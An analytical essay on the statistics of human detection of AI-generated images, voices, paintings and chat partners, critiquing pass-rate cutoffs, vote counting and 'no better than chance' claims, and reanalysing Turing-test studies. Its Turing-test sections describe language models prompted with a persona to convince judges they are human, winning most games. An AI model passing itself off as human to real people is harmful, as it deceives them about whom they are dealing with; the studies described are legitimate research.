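If people's accuracy follows a beta distribution with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 13 points, 34% of them would pass a ten-image test. The table shows the pass rates this hypothetical population would have on other tests, alongside those of a population in which everyone is 78.8% accurate.

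| Images per person | Cutoff | Everyone is 78.8% accurate | Skill varies around 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 9 | 34% | 34% |
| 20 | 15 | 76% | 61% |
| 50 | 32 | over 99% | 80% |

The last column describes the same people in every row. A researcher who showed them ten images could report that two thirds can't tell real from fake, while one who showed them 50 could report that four in five can. In this model, about 95% of people have a true accuracy above 50%, so nearly everyone would pass a long enough test. The last two columns are identical for five and ten images and first differ at 20, so the pass rate on a ten-image test is weak evidence about whether people differ in accuracy.

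The cutoff affects the pass rate as much as the length of the test does. With ten images, 14% of the varied population would pass if all ten answers had to be correct, 34% if nine did and 55% if eight did. Yet people just above and just below a cutoff differ little in ability. In this model, people who score eight have an average true accuracy of 77.5% and people who score nine have one of 82.5%, but only the second group passes when the cutoff is nine.

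The share of people who can spot AI images depends on how accurate a person must be in the long run to count. Being right slightly more than half the time is enough for some purposes, but a newspaper's picture desk would want much higher accuracy.

### Who the volunteers were, and what they were told

The figures also depend on who visited the website. Visitors came from 165 countries, but the researchers did not recruit participants or collect demographic data. People who seek out a test of spotting fakes are probably more interested in AI images than the general public, and may be better at recognising them. The requirement to judge ten images narrowed the group further.

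Participants also learned the right answer after each image, unlike people scrolling through social media. Feedback improved accuracy in a study of AI-written text, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), where people picking the AI text from a pair were right 55.4% of the time without feedback and 65.1% with it. Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they followed a mistaken rule and never found out. A one-sided test would count them as guessing, although they were evidently noticing some difference between the texts.

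Other features of the experiment made the task harder. The images were hand-picked, easy ones were removed, and the website set a random time limit for each image from the sixth onward, ranging from one second to no limit. Participants recognised 72% of AI images in one second and 82% in 20 seconds. The ten-image score therefore combines five unhurried answers with five that were often rushed. Nobody can tell from the published averages whether these influences cancel out, so the 34% applies to this website and these images, not to the public at large.

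### Measuring skill without a cutoff

Researchers can estimate how much people differ without deciding who passes. The range of scores is a poor guide. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), for example, the average participant was right about 61.3% of images, the best about 73% and the worst about 40%, but some of that gap is luck. The beta-binomial model provides a way to remove the luck. If people each judge *n* randomly chosen images, with an average accuracy of *m*, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of σ, then the variance of their scores is

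$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

The first term is the variance that luck would produce if everyone were equally good. Anything beyond it comes from differences between people.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports enough to do the calculation. His web test showed people 20 images drawn at random from a set of 120 real photographs and AI images from Midjourney version 7. 165 people completed 233 sessions. Their accuracy averaged 53.76%, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

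If everyone had been 53.76% accurate, the variance from luck would be 0.5376 × 0.4624 / 20 = 0.0124, which is a standard deviation of 11 points. The observed variance was 0.14² = 0.0196. Subtracting the variance from luck leaves 0.0072, and dividing by 0.95 gives a variance in true skill (σ²) of 0.0075, or a standard deviation of about nine points. If each session counts as a separate person, sampling error makes anything from about six to 11 points plausible. Some people played more than once, so the real uncertainty is a little larger.

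With a beta distribution of that width, about two thirds of participants would do better than a coin toss in the long run, a quarter would be more than 60% accurate, and 3% would be more than 70% accurate. These shares depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, but they are still more useful than a pass rate. On a 20-image test, the cutoff is 15 correct, which about 9% of these people would reach. The headline "91% can't tell" would be wrong about most of that 91%, though many of them would be only slightly better than guessing.

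The model also corrects individual scores for luck. For someone who got 15 of Pavão's 20 images right (75%), the best estimate of their true accuracy is 62%. Most people's true accuracy is close to 54%, so a score of 75% more often comes from a decent spotter who got lucky than from an expert.

Pavão's title overstates his results. The average score is about four standard errors above 50% if only the sessions are treated as a sample. The images are a sample too, and the share of correct answers ranged from 26% to 87% across them. If their difficulty had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would rise from 0.9 to about 1.6 points, leaving the average a little over two standard errors above chance. "We are barely able to" would have been accurate. Pavão also picked the most realistic of several versions of each AI image, arguing that people who share such images online do the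 same. That is a fair reason to use difficult images, but it means the title should refer only to difficult images.

A beta-binomial model works well for tests like his, where each person gets a fresh random selection. When people see the same images, or some sets are harder than others, researchers can use a mixed model, which gives each person and each image a term of its own:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \mu + u_i + v_j$$

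*P* is the probability that person *i* is right about image *j*, and μ sets the general level. A positive *u* means the person is more skilled, and a positive *v* means the image is easier. The model estimates how much *u* and *v* vary. Researchers can add terms for viewing time or the month of the test, and both would be useful with the data from Kamali and colleagues.

### When only the average survives

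Few studies publish individual results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of 30 studies of how well people detect AI-generated content, found that most reported only the share of all answers that were correct. Without individual scores, nobody can calculate how many people beat chance or how much their skill varied.

Readers may mistake a share of answers for a share of people. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, a Microsoft study by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people and found that 62% of the answers were right. PetaPixel's headline, *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), presents this as a share of people, although the article gives the figure correctly. According to TechSpot, the quiz showed 15 images at a time. If everyone were 62% accurate, all of them would have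 some ability but only 12% would reach the cutoff of 12 right answers, and neither share is close to the one in the headline.

Some surveys count the people who pass but use a round number as the pass mark. *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, by the survey company Conjointly, reports that none of 310 American adults got every image right, and gives the share who got at least 70%. The company's later survey used 12 images, so reaching 70% would take nine correct answers. Since 7% of guessers would manage that, a change in the share who pass would be hard to interpret without knowing how many passed by luck.

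In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested fewer people on more images each. They collected 2,544 judgments from 32 intelligence analysts, or about 80 per analyst. The analysts were right 72% of the time before training. Someone with that accuracy has a better than 99% chance of beating the cutoff on 80 images, so the experiment could have identified nearly every capable analyst. With so few people, however, the estimate of the training's effect is imprecise. Accuracy rose by nine points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 15.4.

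### Newer images are harder

The images that Kamali and colleagues used date from 2024 or earlier, and generators have improved since. In late 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a comparison of images from old and new generators. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, a rate the full title describes as "close to chance".

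Whether labelling 54% of AI images as AI is close to chance depends on how often people give the same answer for real photographs. If they also label 54% of real photographs as AI, they can't tell the difference. If they label only 37% of real photographs as AI, they can, even though they still miss nearly half the AI images. The 17-point difference is easier to interpret than the 54% alone, because a general habit of answering "AI" would raise both figures.

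Pavão's participants correctly identified 52% of AI images and 56% of real ones, which supports the view that recent images give people few clues about whether they are real. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports similar results from a 12-image survey, in which people correctly identified 52% of AI images and 49% of real ones.

A modest-looking change in average accuracy can greatly change how many people pass. Suppose people now average 54% on real and AI images together and take the ten-image test from 2024. If they were all equally skilled, 2% would pass by scoring nine or more. If their skill varied as widely as in the model of the 2024 results, about 6% would. A drop in the average from 75% to 54% would therefore cut the pass rate from 34% to about 6% or less.

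## Group averages and "no better than chance" in studies of AI faces, voices and paintings

Researchers can describe an average score of about 54% as a failure or a success. Pavão concluded that people are "not able" to identify AI images after his participants averaged 53.8%. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that listeners, who averaged 54.0% on cloned voices, did significantly better than chance.

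Ivory and colleagues tested 172 people aged 18 to 30. Each person judged 40 faces, half of them photographs and half generated with Adobe Firefly, and 40 short voice recordings, half of them human and half clones made with an ElevenLabs tool. Each face appeared for 2.75 seconds, and each recording played once. They judged about 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices correctly. Both averages were significantly above chance (p < 0.001), but the margin was about 15.5 points for faces and only four for voices.

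### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy depends on how well people can tell two things apart and on how readily they give one of the answers. Psychologists separate these two factors with signal detection theory, which starts from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. In this study, a hit is a real face or voice that the participant calls real, and a false alarm is a synthetic one that the participant calls real.

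The theory assumes that every recording gives the listener some impression of realness. The impressions from human voices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and so do the impressions from clones. The listener answers "real" whenever the impression is above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

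$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that people call synthetic items real just as often as real ones. A negative d′ means that they tend to get the two the wrong way round. A negative *c* means that they lean towards answering "real".

| | Faces | Voices |
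|---|---|---|
| Real items called real (hits) | 73.6% | 56.5% |
| Synthetic items called real (false alarms) | 42.7% | 48.6% |
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Average d′ | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Average *c* | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Participants with 50% accuracy or less | 12.8% | 35.5% |

Ivory and colleagues give hits and false alarms as shares of all 40 items, so the table doubles their figures. For voices, *z*(56.5%) is 0.16 and *z*(48.6%) is −0.04, which gives the d′ of 0.20. Two bell curves separated by that amount overlap by 92%, compared with 67% at the d′ of 0.85 for faces.

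Bias can hide sensitivity. Suppose a woman has the average d′ for faces but is very trusting, with a *c* of −1. She would call 92% of real faces real, but also 72% of synthetic ones. Her accuracy would be 60%, compared with 66% for an unbiased person with the same d′. If a study reported only that she caught 28% of synthetic faces, she would look much worse than a guesser.

The share of real items that people call real also depends on the other items in the test. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made the clones that Ivory and colleagues later used. They played the same 40 human recordings in two experiments with 50 listeners each. Listeners called 81% of the human recordings human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but only 62% when the other voices were clones.

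### A four-point advantage

A p-value below 0.001 doesn't mean that the listeners were good at the task. Individual scores on the voices had a standard deviation of about nine points, so with 172 people the standard error was about 0.7 points. Any average above 51.3% would have been significantly above chance. With a hundred times as many people, 50.2% would have been enough.

Someone who is right 54% of the time would misjudge 46 recordings out of 100, compared with 50 for someone guessing by coin flip, so their judgment would be a poor defence against a fraudulent phone call.

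The individual voice scores are close to what would be expected if all 172 participants had been equally accurate. If everyone had been exactly 54% accurate, about 37% would have scored 50% or less, and 61 participants (35.5%) did. If everyone had been guessing, the figure would have been about 56%. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that about a third of people can't hear the difference and the rest can.

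The method that removed luck from Pavão's scores gives a standard deviation in true skill of about four points for voices, though anything from zero to six would fit, and about nine for faces. If true accuracy on voices follows a bell curve with a mean of 54% and a standard deviation of four points, about five in six people are better than a coin toss, and only about one in 15 would be right more than 60% of the time. The average for voices therefore describes most individuals fairly well, since most probably have a slight ability and very few have a useful one.

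The significance test accounts for variation among listeners but not among voices. The experiment used 80 recordings, and each listener heard half of them. If the recordings' difficulty varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for generalizing to other voice clones of this kind would be 1.8 points rather than 0.7. The average would then be only a little over two standard errors above chance.

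### No significant sensitivity, or no sensitivity?

Lavan and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion about the same clones. In their first experiment with the clones, the average d′ was 0.10 (p = 0.100), and they wrote that listeners had "no sensitivity" to the difference between clones and human voices. A week later they ran another experiment with 50 listeners that also included the generic synthetic voices, and d′ for the clones was 0.13 (p = 0.018), which is significant.

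The results of the two experiments barely differed. The 95% interval for d′ runs from −0.02 to 0.22 in the first and from 0.03 to 0.23 in the second. The first result was borderline, since the test was two-sided and a one-sided test would have given p = 0.050. Lavan and colleagues noted that the second result was significant and that d′ was still very low, but their general discussion calls voice clones indistinguishable from human voices.

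A pooled estimate would avoid these changes of verdict. A precision-weighted average of the two experiments and the one by Ivory and colleagues gives a d′ of 0.16 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.21). An unbiased listener with that sensitivity would be right about 53% of the time. The estimate applies only to these clones of 40 speakers and ignores differences between the experiments, such as the listeners' ages.

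To argue that people can't tell the difference between AI and human examples, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin they fixed in advance. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, explains that they need a margin because no amount of data can show that an effect is exactly zero. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

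Suppose the researchers had decided beforehand that an average within five points of 50% is too small a difference from chance to matter. For an unbiased listener, that corresponds to a d′ between about −0.25 and 0.25. The first clone experiment would pass this test because its 90% interval, 0.00 to 0.20, lies within that range. Lavan and colleagues' data would then have supported the claim that any sensitivity was too small to matter. The voice result from Ivory and colleagues would narrowly fail, because its 90% interval runs from 52.9% to 55.1%. With a margin of ten points it would pass easily, and the same average would be both significantly better than chance and significantly within ten points of it.

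Ivory and colleagues also treated a nonsignificant result as the absence of a relationship. They mainly asked whether people who are good at spotting synthetic faces are also good at spotting synthetic voices. The relationship between the two d′ scores had p = 0.053, and they concluded in the paper's title that detection "is not domain-general". The relationship between people's biases on the two tasks had p = 0.030, and they reported it as weak but real. The correlations behind these opposite conclusions are almost the same, at about 0.15 and 0.17.

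They acknowledge that the design may partly explain the missing relationship, and argue that a correlation this small would have little practical importance even if it were significant. But short tests weaken measured correlations. Most of the variation in the voice scores is luck, so even if the people best at judging images were also the best at judging voices, the expected correlation would be only about 0.35. The measured correlation of 0.15 is therefore compatible with anything from no link between the two abilities to a strong one.

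### Seventeen verdicts and 2,285 people

*Is it Cake or is it AI?*, the systematic review from April 2026, sorted its 30 studies by their authors' conclusions. In 17 studies, with 2,285 participants, the authors lacked confidence that people could detect AI content better than chance. In six studies, with 916 participants, they concluded the opposite, and in the other seven they took no clear position. Overall, the review concludes that people, on average, don't reliably do better than chance.

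Two of the 17 studies supplied 1,165 of the 2,285 participants. About half of the studies had 60 participants or fewer, and three had only six, seven and eight. The 17 include a study by Wachholz and colleagues, who asked six people to identify AI-written plans for half-marathon training, although the participants' accuracy was 67%. The review's method gives that result a 95% interval of 30% to 90%.

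Vote counting, which tallies how many studies found a significant result, is particularly misleading when studies are small. Suppose people are 60% accurate on average, with a standard deviation in skill of ten points, and eight of them each judge 20 items in a study. The study's power is just under 40%, so most such studies would fail to find a significant ability even though it exists. If 17 teams each ran a study with 40% power, the probability that a majority would get a significant result is about 20%. With 51 teams, it would fall to about 7%. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, describe how adding studies can make vote counting more likely to give the wrong answer. McKenzie and Brennan (2019), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, part of the Cochrane Handbook for medical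 reviews, call vote counting based on significance "unacceptable".

Pooling the same 17 imaginary studies would give an average of about 60% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is very strong evidence that people do better than chance. An equivalence test would also keep researchers from claiming too much from a small study. Even if eight raters averaged exactly 50%, the 90% interval would extend about ten points in each direction, so the result could not rule out a true accuracy of 45% or 55%.

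Small studies can also mislead in the other direction. In an example from *Why vote-counting is bad*, two studies with a total of 50 people find an effect and outvote a study of 550 people that finds almost none. In the review, two of the six favourable verdicts come from studies with two raters each. In one of these studies, the raters were expert poets, and both recognised an AI-written poem.

Some of the 17 verdicts were not about chance performance. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), 300 listeners judged 40 clips each. They were right about 67.4% of real voices and 60.8% of clones, both far above chance. "Poorly equipped" fairly describes people who miss two clones in five, but they still have some ability to detect them. The 17 also include Kober and colleagues, whose participants identified an AI conversation partner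 52% of the time when nobody had warned them and 85% when they knew that the partner might be a chatbot. The review counts Lavan and colleagues among the six favourable studies, presumably because listeners easily recognised the generic voices.

The review also plots an accuracy estimate for each study, but calculates its confidence interval as if each participant had made only one judgment, which makes the interval too wide when people judged many items. By this method, the 54.0% accuracy on voices from Ivory and colleagues would have an interval of 46% to 61% instead of 53% to 55%, so a clearly significant result would look like guessing. Even with such wide intervals, the review's chart places both the accuracy measured by Barrington and colleagues and the 85% from Kober and colleagues above 50%.

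The review acknowledges that it lacked individual scores from most of the studies, so it could not reconstruct each participant's accuracy, and its estimates assume that people within a study performed similarly. It did not pool the results because the studies differed too much. That was reasonable, because a single average for radiology reports, restaurant reviews and faces would mean very little. But the same differences are a reason not to add up the studies' verdicts. Separate pooled estimates for each kind of content, with a measure of how much results vary between studies, would have been more useful, though they would have required data that many of the studies did not include.

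### Six pairs of paintings

In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) published results for every item and corrected them for multiple comparisons. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to imitate the subject, composition and style of six museum paintings. They then showed 356 people each painting beside its imitation and asked them to pick the AI image. Participants were right 54.9% of the time (95% interval 52.5% to 57.3%).

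| Original painting | Picked the AI image | Adjusted p | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hals, *The Merry Drinker* | 86.2% | < 0.001 | above |
| Moroni, *Gian Lodovico Madruzzo* | 39.9% | < 0.001 | below |
| Whistler, portrait of Arthur Jerome Eddy | 61.2% | < 0.001 | above |
| Reynolds, *Lady Sarah Bunbury* | 53.4% | 0.223 | no significant difference |
| Wood, *American Gothic* | 32.6% | < 0.001 | below |
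| Smibert, *Richard Bill* | 56.2% | 0.045 | above |

Huang and colleagues used Holm's method to correct for running six tests. The correction mattered most for the Smibert portrait, whose uncorrected p-value was about 0.022. That was the fifth smallest of the six, so Holm's method doubled it to 0.045, which is still significant. The Bonferroni correction would have multiplied it by six, to about 0.14.

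Huang and colleagues also tested three groups of participants against chance, again with Holm's correction. People with some art education averaged 58.4%, which was significantly above chance. People with professional training averaged 52.6% and people with no art background 46.6%, and neither average differed significantly from 50%. There were only 57 professionals, and the interval for their average runs from 46% to 59%, which includes the average of the group with some art education. When the researchers compared those two groups directly, the difference was not significant, and they explicitly reject the idea that their data show experts to be worse.

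The 356 participants are enough to show that most people recognised the imitation of Hals's *The Merry Drinker*, but six pairs are too few to show that people can recognise AI paintings in general. An interval for the average that accounts for variation between pairs runs from about 35% to 75%. Without the Hals pair, the average falls from 54.9% to 48.7%, so the overall success depends on a single painting. Huang and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to these six pairs.

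The study provides even less evidence about individuals. Someone guessing at random would get at least five of the six right 11% of the time, so only a perfect score would count as significant. The published standard deviations are also inconsistent. Scores have a standard deviation of 23 points across all participants but 19, about what luck alone would produce, in each of the two subgroups that make up the sample. This is impossible when the subgroups' averages are so close.

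The most interesting results are the two below chance. Of 356 participants, 67% mistook an imitation of Grant Wood's *American Gothic* for the original. If they had been unable to see any difference, about half would have chosen each image, and a split this uneven would practically never happen. Participants must have noticed something and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the smooth surfaces, hard outlines and stiff poses of the original match what people expect from AI. They didn't test this explanation or ask who already knew the painting. Whatever the cause, people who follow a mistaken rule, such as "smooth paint means AI", could learn a better one, but no rule will help people who see no difference between the images.

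Several of the 17 studies in the review also found results below chance. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, 37 children had an average d′ of −0.08. They were significantly worse than chance at judging faces (43% accuracy) but significantly better than chance at judging objects (54%). Alkhofi found that 20 university instructors recognised machine translations only 28% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because the figure appears to cover only the machine translations. The instructors may have confused the two kinds of text, or they may have preferred to answer "human", and we would need their false-alarm rate to tell which. In the paintings study, every question showed one image of each kind, so a tendency to answer "AI" or "human" could not have affected the score.

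When some items mislead people and others help them, the errors and successes can cancel out in the average. On four of the five pairs without the Hals painting, participants significantly favoured one image over the other, but the average across all five was 48.7%, which does not differ significantly from 50%. A study that reported only this average could have concluded that people can't tell AI paintings from human ones.

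## When a model passes the Turing test

The Turing test, like the paintings study, asks people to choose between two options. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which claim to be human, and then decides which one is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of games. The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2025 and was published in PNAS in May 2026.

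In an earlier paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen used a simpler test in which each judge talked to one partner. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real humans human 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass, but the 13-point gap means judges had some ability to tell the two apart. The rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.34. Judges with that sensitivity would correctly pick the person about 59% of the time if they could compare GPT-4 and a person side by side. The three-party test measures this comparison directly, and its chance level really is 50%.

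### One judge and two witnesses

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then 158 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human "witness" the judge had to identify. The judge messaged both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose one. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

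The AI witnesses were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that served as a control. A basic prompt gave the language models the rules of the game, some recent news, and instructions to convince the judge that they were human. A longer prompt also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

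The researchers chose these two models and this persona after an exploratory study of seven models and five prompts. They then tested the winners again on new participants, with preregistered hypotheses, which avoided the inflated scores that usually result from picking the best of many combinations.

A model's win rate is the share of its games in which the judge picked it as the human. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published wins and losses.

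| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both pools | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 67% to 78% |
| Llama with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 50% to 62% |
| Llama, basic prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% | 30% to 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% | 28% to 44% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% | 17% to 31% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% | 15% to 30% |

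### Two standards for passing

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human. They describe the statistical criterion as a win rate "not significantly different from 50%", but their main tests are one-sided and look only for win rates below 50%. GPT-4.5 therefore passes at 73%, and so does Llama at 45% among undergraduates, because 49 wins in 108 games is not significantly below half. (The paper gives p = 0.08 for this result, but its own test statistic corresponds to 0.17. The verdict is the same.)

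They also tested the stronger hypothesis that a model's win rate is significantly above 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona met this standard in both pools and Llama met it on Prolific, each with p < 0.001. These results would remain significant after correcting for all twelve win rates in the table.

Fewer games make the stronger standard harder to meet and the weaker one easier. With four games, no model can fail the weaker standard, because even losing all four gives a p-value of 0.0625. The next table shows the effect of more games for ELIZA and for a hypothetical model that judges correctly identify as a machine 60% of the time.

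| Games | Lowest win rate that passes | Chance that a model with a true win rate of 40% passes | Chance that ELIZA (23%) passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 95% | 71% |
| 20 | 30% | 87% | 30% |
| 50 | 38% | 66% | 1% |
| 100 | 42% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 250 | 45% | 7% | under 0.1% |

A researcher who wanted a 1960s chatbot to pass the Turing test could therefore do it with ten games and a little luck.

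Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion depends on a null result, and they included ELIZA to show that their judges were paying attention. The judges caught ELIZA three times in four, which they would not have done by guessing at random. But ELIZA performs far worse than a human, so catching it doesn't show that the experiment could detect a small difference. With 108 games, a model that judges catch 55% of the time would still pass about four times in five.

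GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt shows how much the number of games matters. It won 32 of 76 games on Prolific, and Jones and Bergen describe it as indistinguishable from humans in that pool (p = 0.09). At the same 42% win rate, it would have been significantly worse than a human over about 110 games. They don't claim that it robustly passes, since it clearly failed with undergraduates.

Llama's overall win rate is close to the 0.05 significance threshold. In a two-sided test, a rate of 56% becomes significantly different from 50% at about 267 games. Llama played 247 and won 56.3% of them. An exact test gives p = 0.056 and the usual approximation gives p = 0.049, so whether Llama counts as equalling humans or beating them depends on the formula. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes the 56% as "statistically indistinguishable" from the people Llama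 competed against. The researchers would have needed about 540 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 56%.

If the researchers had decided in advance to count any win rate from 40% to 60% as equivalent to 50%, Llama would have narrowly failed the equivalence test, because its 90% interval, 51.1% to 61.5%, extends past 60%. A model with a true win rate of exactly 50% would need about 215 games for an 80% chance of passing, or about 860 if the margin were five points instead of ten.

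GPT-4.5 would fail any such equivalence test because it wins too often. A non-inferiority test is a better choice because it checks only the lower end of the margin. With a ten-point margin, GPT-4.5 with the persona passes in both pools, so the claim about it is solid. Llama's result depends on who took part. It passes on Prolific but not among undergraduates, where its 90% interval starts at 37.5%.

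### What 73% of games means for the judges

Roughly 73% of the judges who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona picked it as the human, but each of them faced it only once. The result therefore doesn't show that the model fools 73% of people and that the other 27% can spot it.

Three imaginary populations of judges would each give a win rate of 73%. In the first, every judge has a 73% chance of picking the model. In the second, 73% of judges always pick it and 27% never do. In the third, 46% always pick it and the rest toss a coin. With one game per judge, the data would look the same. If everyone played a second game against the same model, the share fooled both times would be 53% in the first population, 73% in the second and 60% in the third.

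The variance formula used for Pavão's image test leads to the same conclusion, because with one item per person it multiplies the term for differences in skill by zero. Llama's 56% could come from a population in which 20% of judges always recognise it as the machine, 32% always choose it as the human, and 48% guess.

Combining each judge's four games doesn't solve the problem, because the four opponents were different and usually varied widely in difficulty. Four games are also too few for even a perfect score to be statistically significant, so no judge could have shown an individual ability to beat chance.

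Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have given the right answer 73% of the time. Many of the judges must have noticed a difference between the model and the person but misread it. Jones and Bergen concede that, in one sense, a model this different from humans has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that two real people would also differ in how human they seem to a judge, and that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human.

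Press reports handled the 73% figure fairly well. In *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*, Bradley (2026) wrote that GPT-4.5 tricked the judges "73% of the time", which correctly refers to games, and mentioned the persona and the short chats. Other headlines, including Rao's (2026) *AI has passed the Turing test*, omitted these conditions, although GPT-4.5 lost almost two games in three without the persona.

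### Undergraduates and Prolific workers

Every AI witness did worse against undergraduates than against Prolific workers. The difference was 19 points for Llama with the persona (p = 0.002), so its overall win rate of 56% describes neither pool. Llama would have finished slightly behind humans in a study with only undergraduates and well ahead in one with only Prolific workers.

Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge, such as campus lunch spots and the latest slang. Students also asked more about logic and mathematics, while Prolific workers asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. But students were more accurate with all but one strategy, so their choice of questions doesn't fully explain the gap. The gap also doesn't prove that students are better judges, because the human witnesses in their games were students too and may have been easier to recognise.

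Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Judges did best when they typed something strange or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions. The researchers note that the few judges who did this may have been more skilful to begin with.

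### Seventy-two thousand judgments

In a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 72,191 judgments from 1,916 human judges. The judges assessed responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks: captioning images, associating words, conversing, naming an image's main colour, listing objects, and moving their eyes over a picture. A judge usually saw one response, or read one finished conversation, and decided whether it came from a human or an AI.

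Zhang and colleagues give each task a detectability score, which is the average of the share of human responses that judges called human and the share of AI responses that they called AI. Guessing gives 0.50. The scores were 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations, and scores calculated from the published rates for the three vision tasks are 0.57 or 0.58. The researchers conclude that AI systems are "not far from" passing.

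The captioning task alone had 22,680 judgments, enough to put 0.57 clearly above 0.50, so these systems would have failed under Jones and Bergen's criterion. Yet the captioning judges were about as sensitive as the judges of GPT-4 in 2024. In a side-by-side test, they would have given the AI systems a win rate of about 41%. GPT-4.5 with its basic prompt passed on Prolific with a win rate of 42% over 76 games, so whether a system passes can depend on the size of the study even when performance is nearly identical.

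The extra judges hardly changed the estimates. An earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), had 25,650 tests and 1,126 judges, and its three language scores were the same to two decimal places. Testing more tasks and systems strengthened the claim more, since the small advantage appeared in both language and vision. It also revealed differences between systems that an average hides. Judges recognised 60% of one AI system's captions as AI-generated, but only 37% of another's.

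Changing the format had a much larger effect. When judges could question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo live, they identified the human every time, although ChatGPT-3.5 had been one of the better imitators when judges only read conversations. The researchers then ran 188 live trials with 28 people and a version of Llama 3 without safeguards. Safeguards normally make a model reveal that it is an AI when someone asks it an unsafe question. Judges made some mistakes in these trials, but they became more accurate as the conversation went on.

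### Longer chats, personas and expert judges

The three-party games lasted five minutes, as Turing suggested, but critics can object that this is too short. Jones and Bergen also ran a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59.3% of its games and Llama won 55.6%, while ELIZA won 16.8%. Both language models passed, and the researchers concluded that time pressure did not explain the original result.

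That is good evidence against the claim that any longer conversation would expose the models, but it is less informative about whether extra time helps judges. Llama's win rate on Prolific was nine points lower than in the five-minute games, with a 95% interval for the drop of −2 to 20 points. In the five-minute study, longer games were also associated with more accurate judgments of Llama (p = 0.0125), though not of AI witnesses overall. Jones and Bergen accept that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding.

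Another objection is that people did part of the work by writing the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting what it is, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This reply is convincing as a defence of the claim that a model can pass, but it doesn't support the broader claim that models pass by themselves, since GPT-4.5 scored 37 points lower with a prompt that stated the goal but left out the character. The human witnesses weren't coached this way, and the researchers suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

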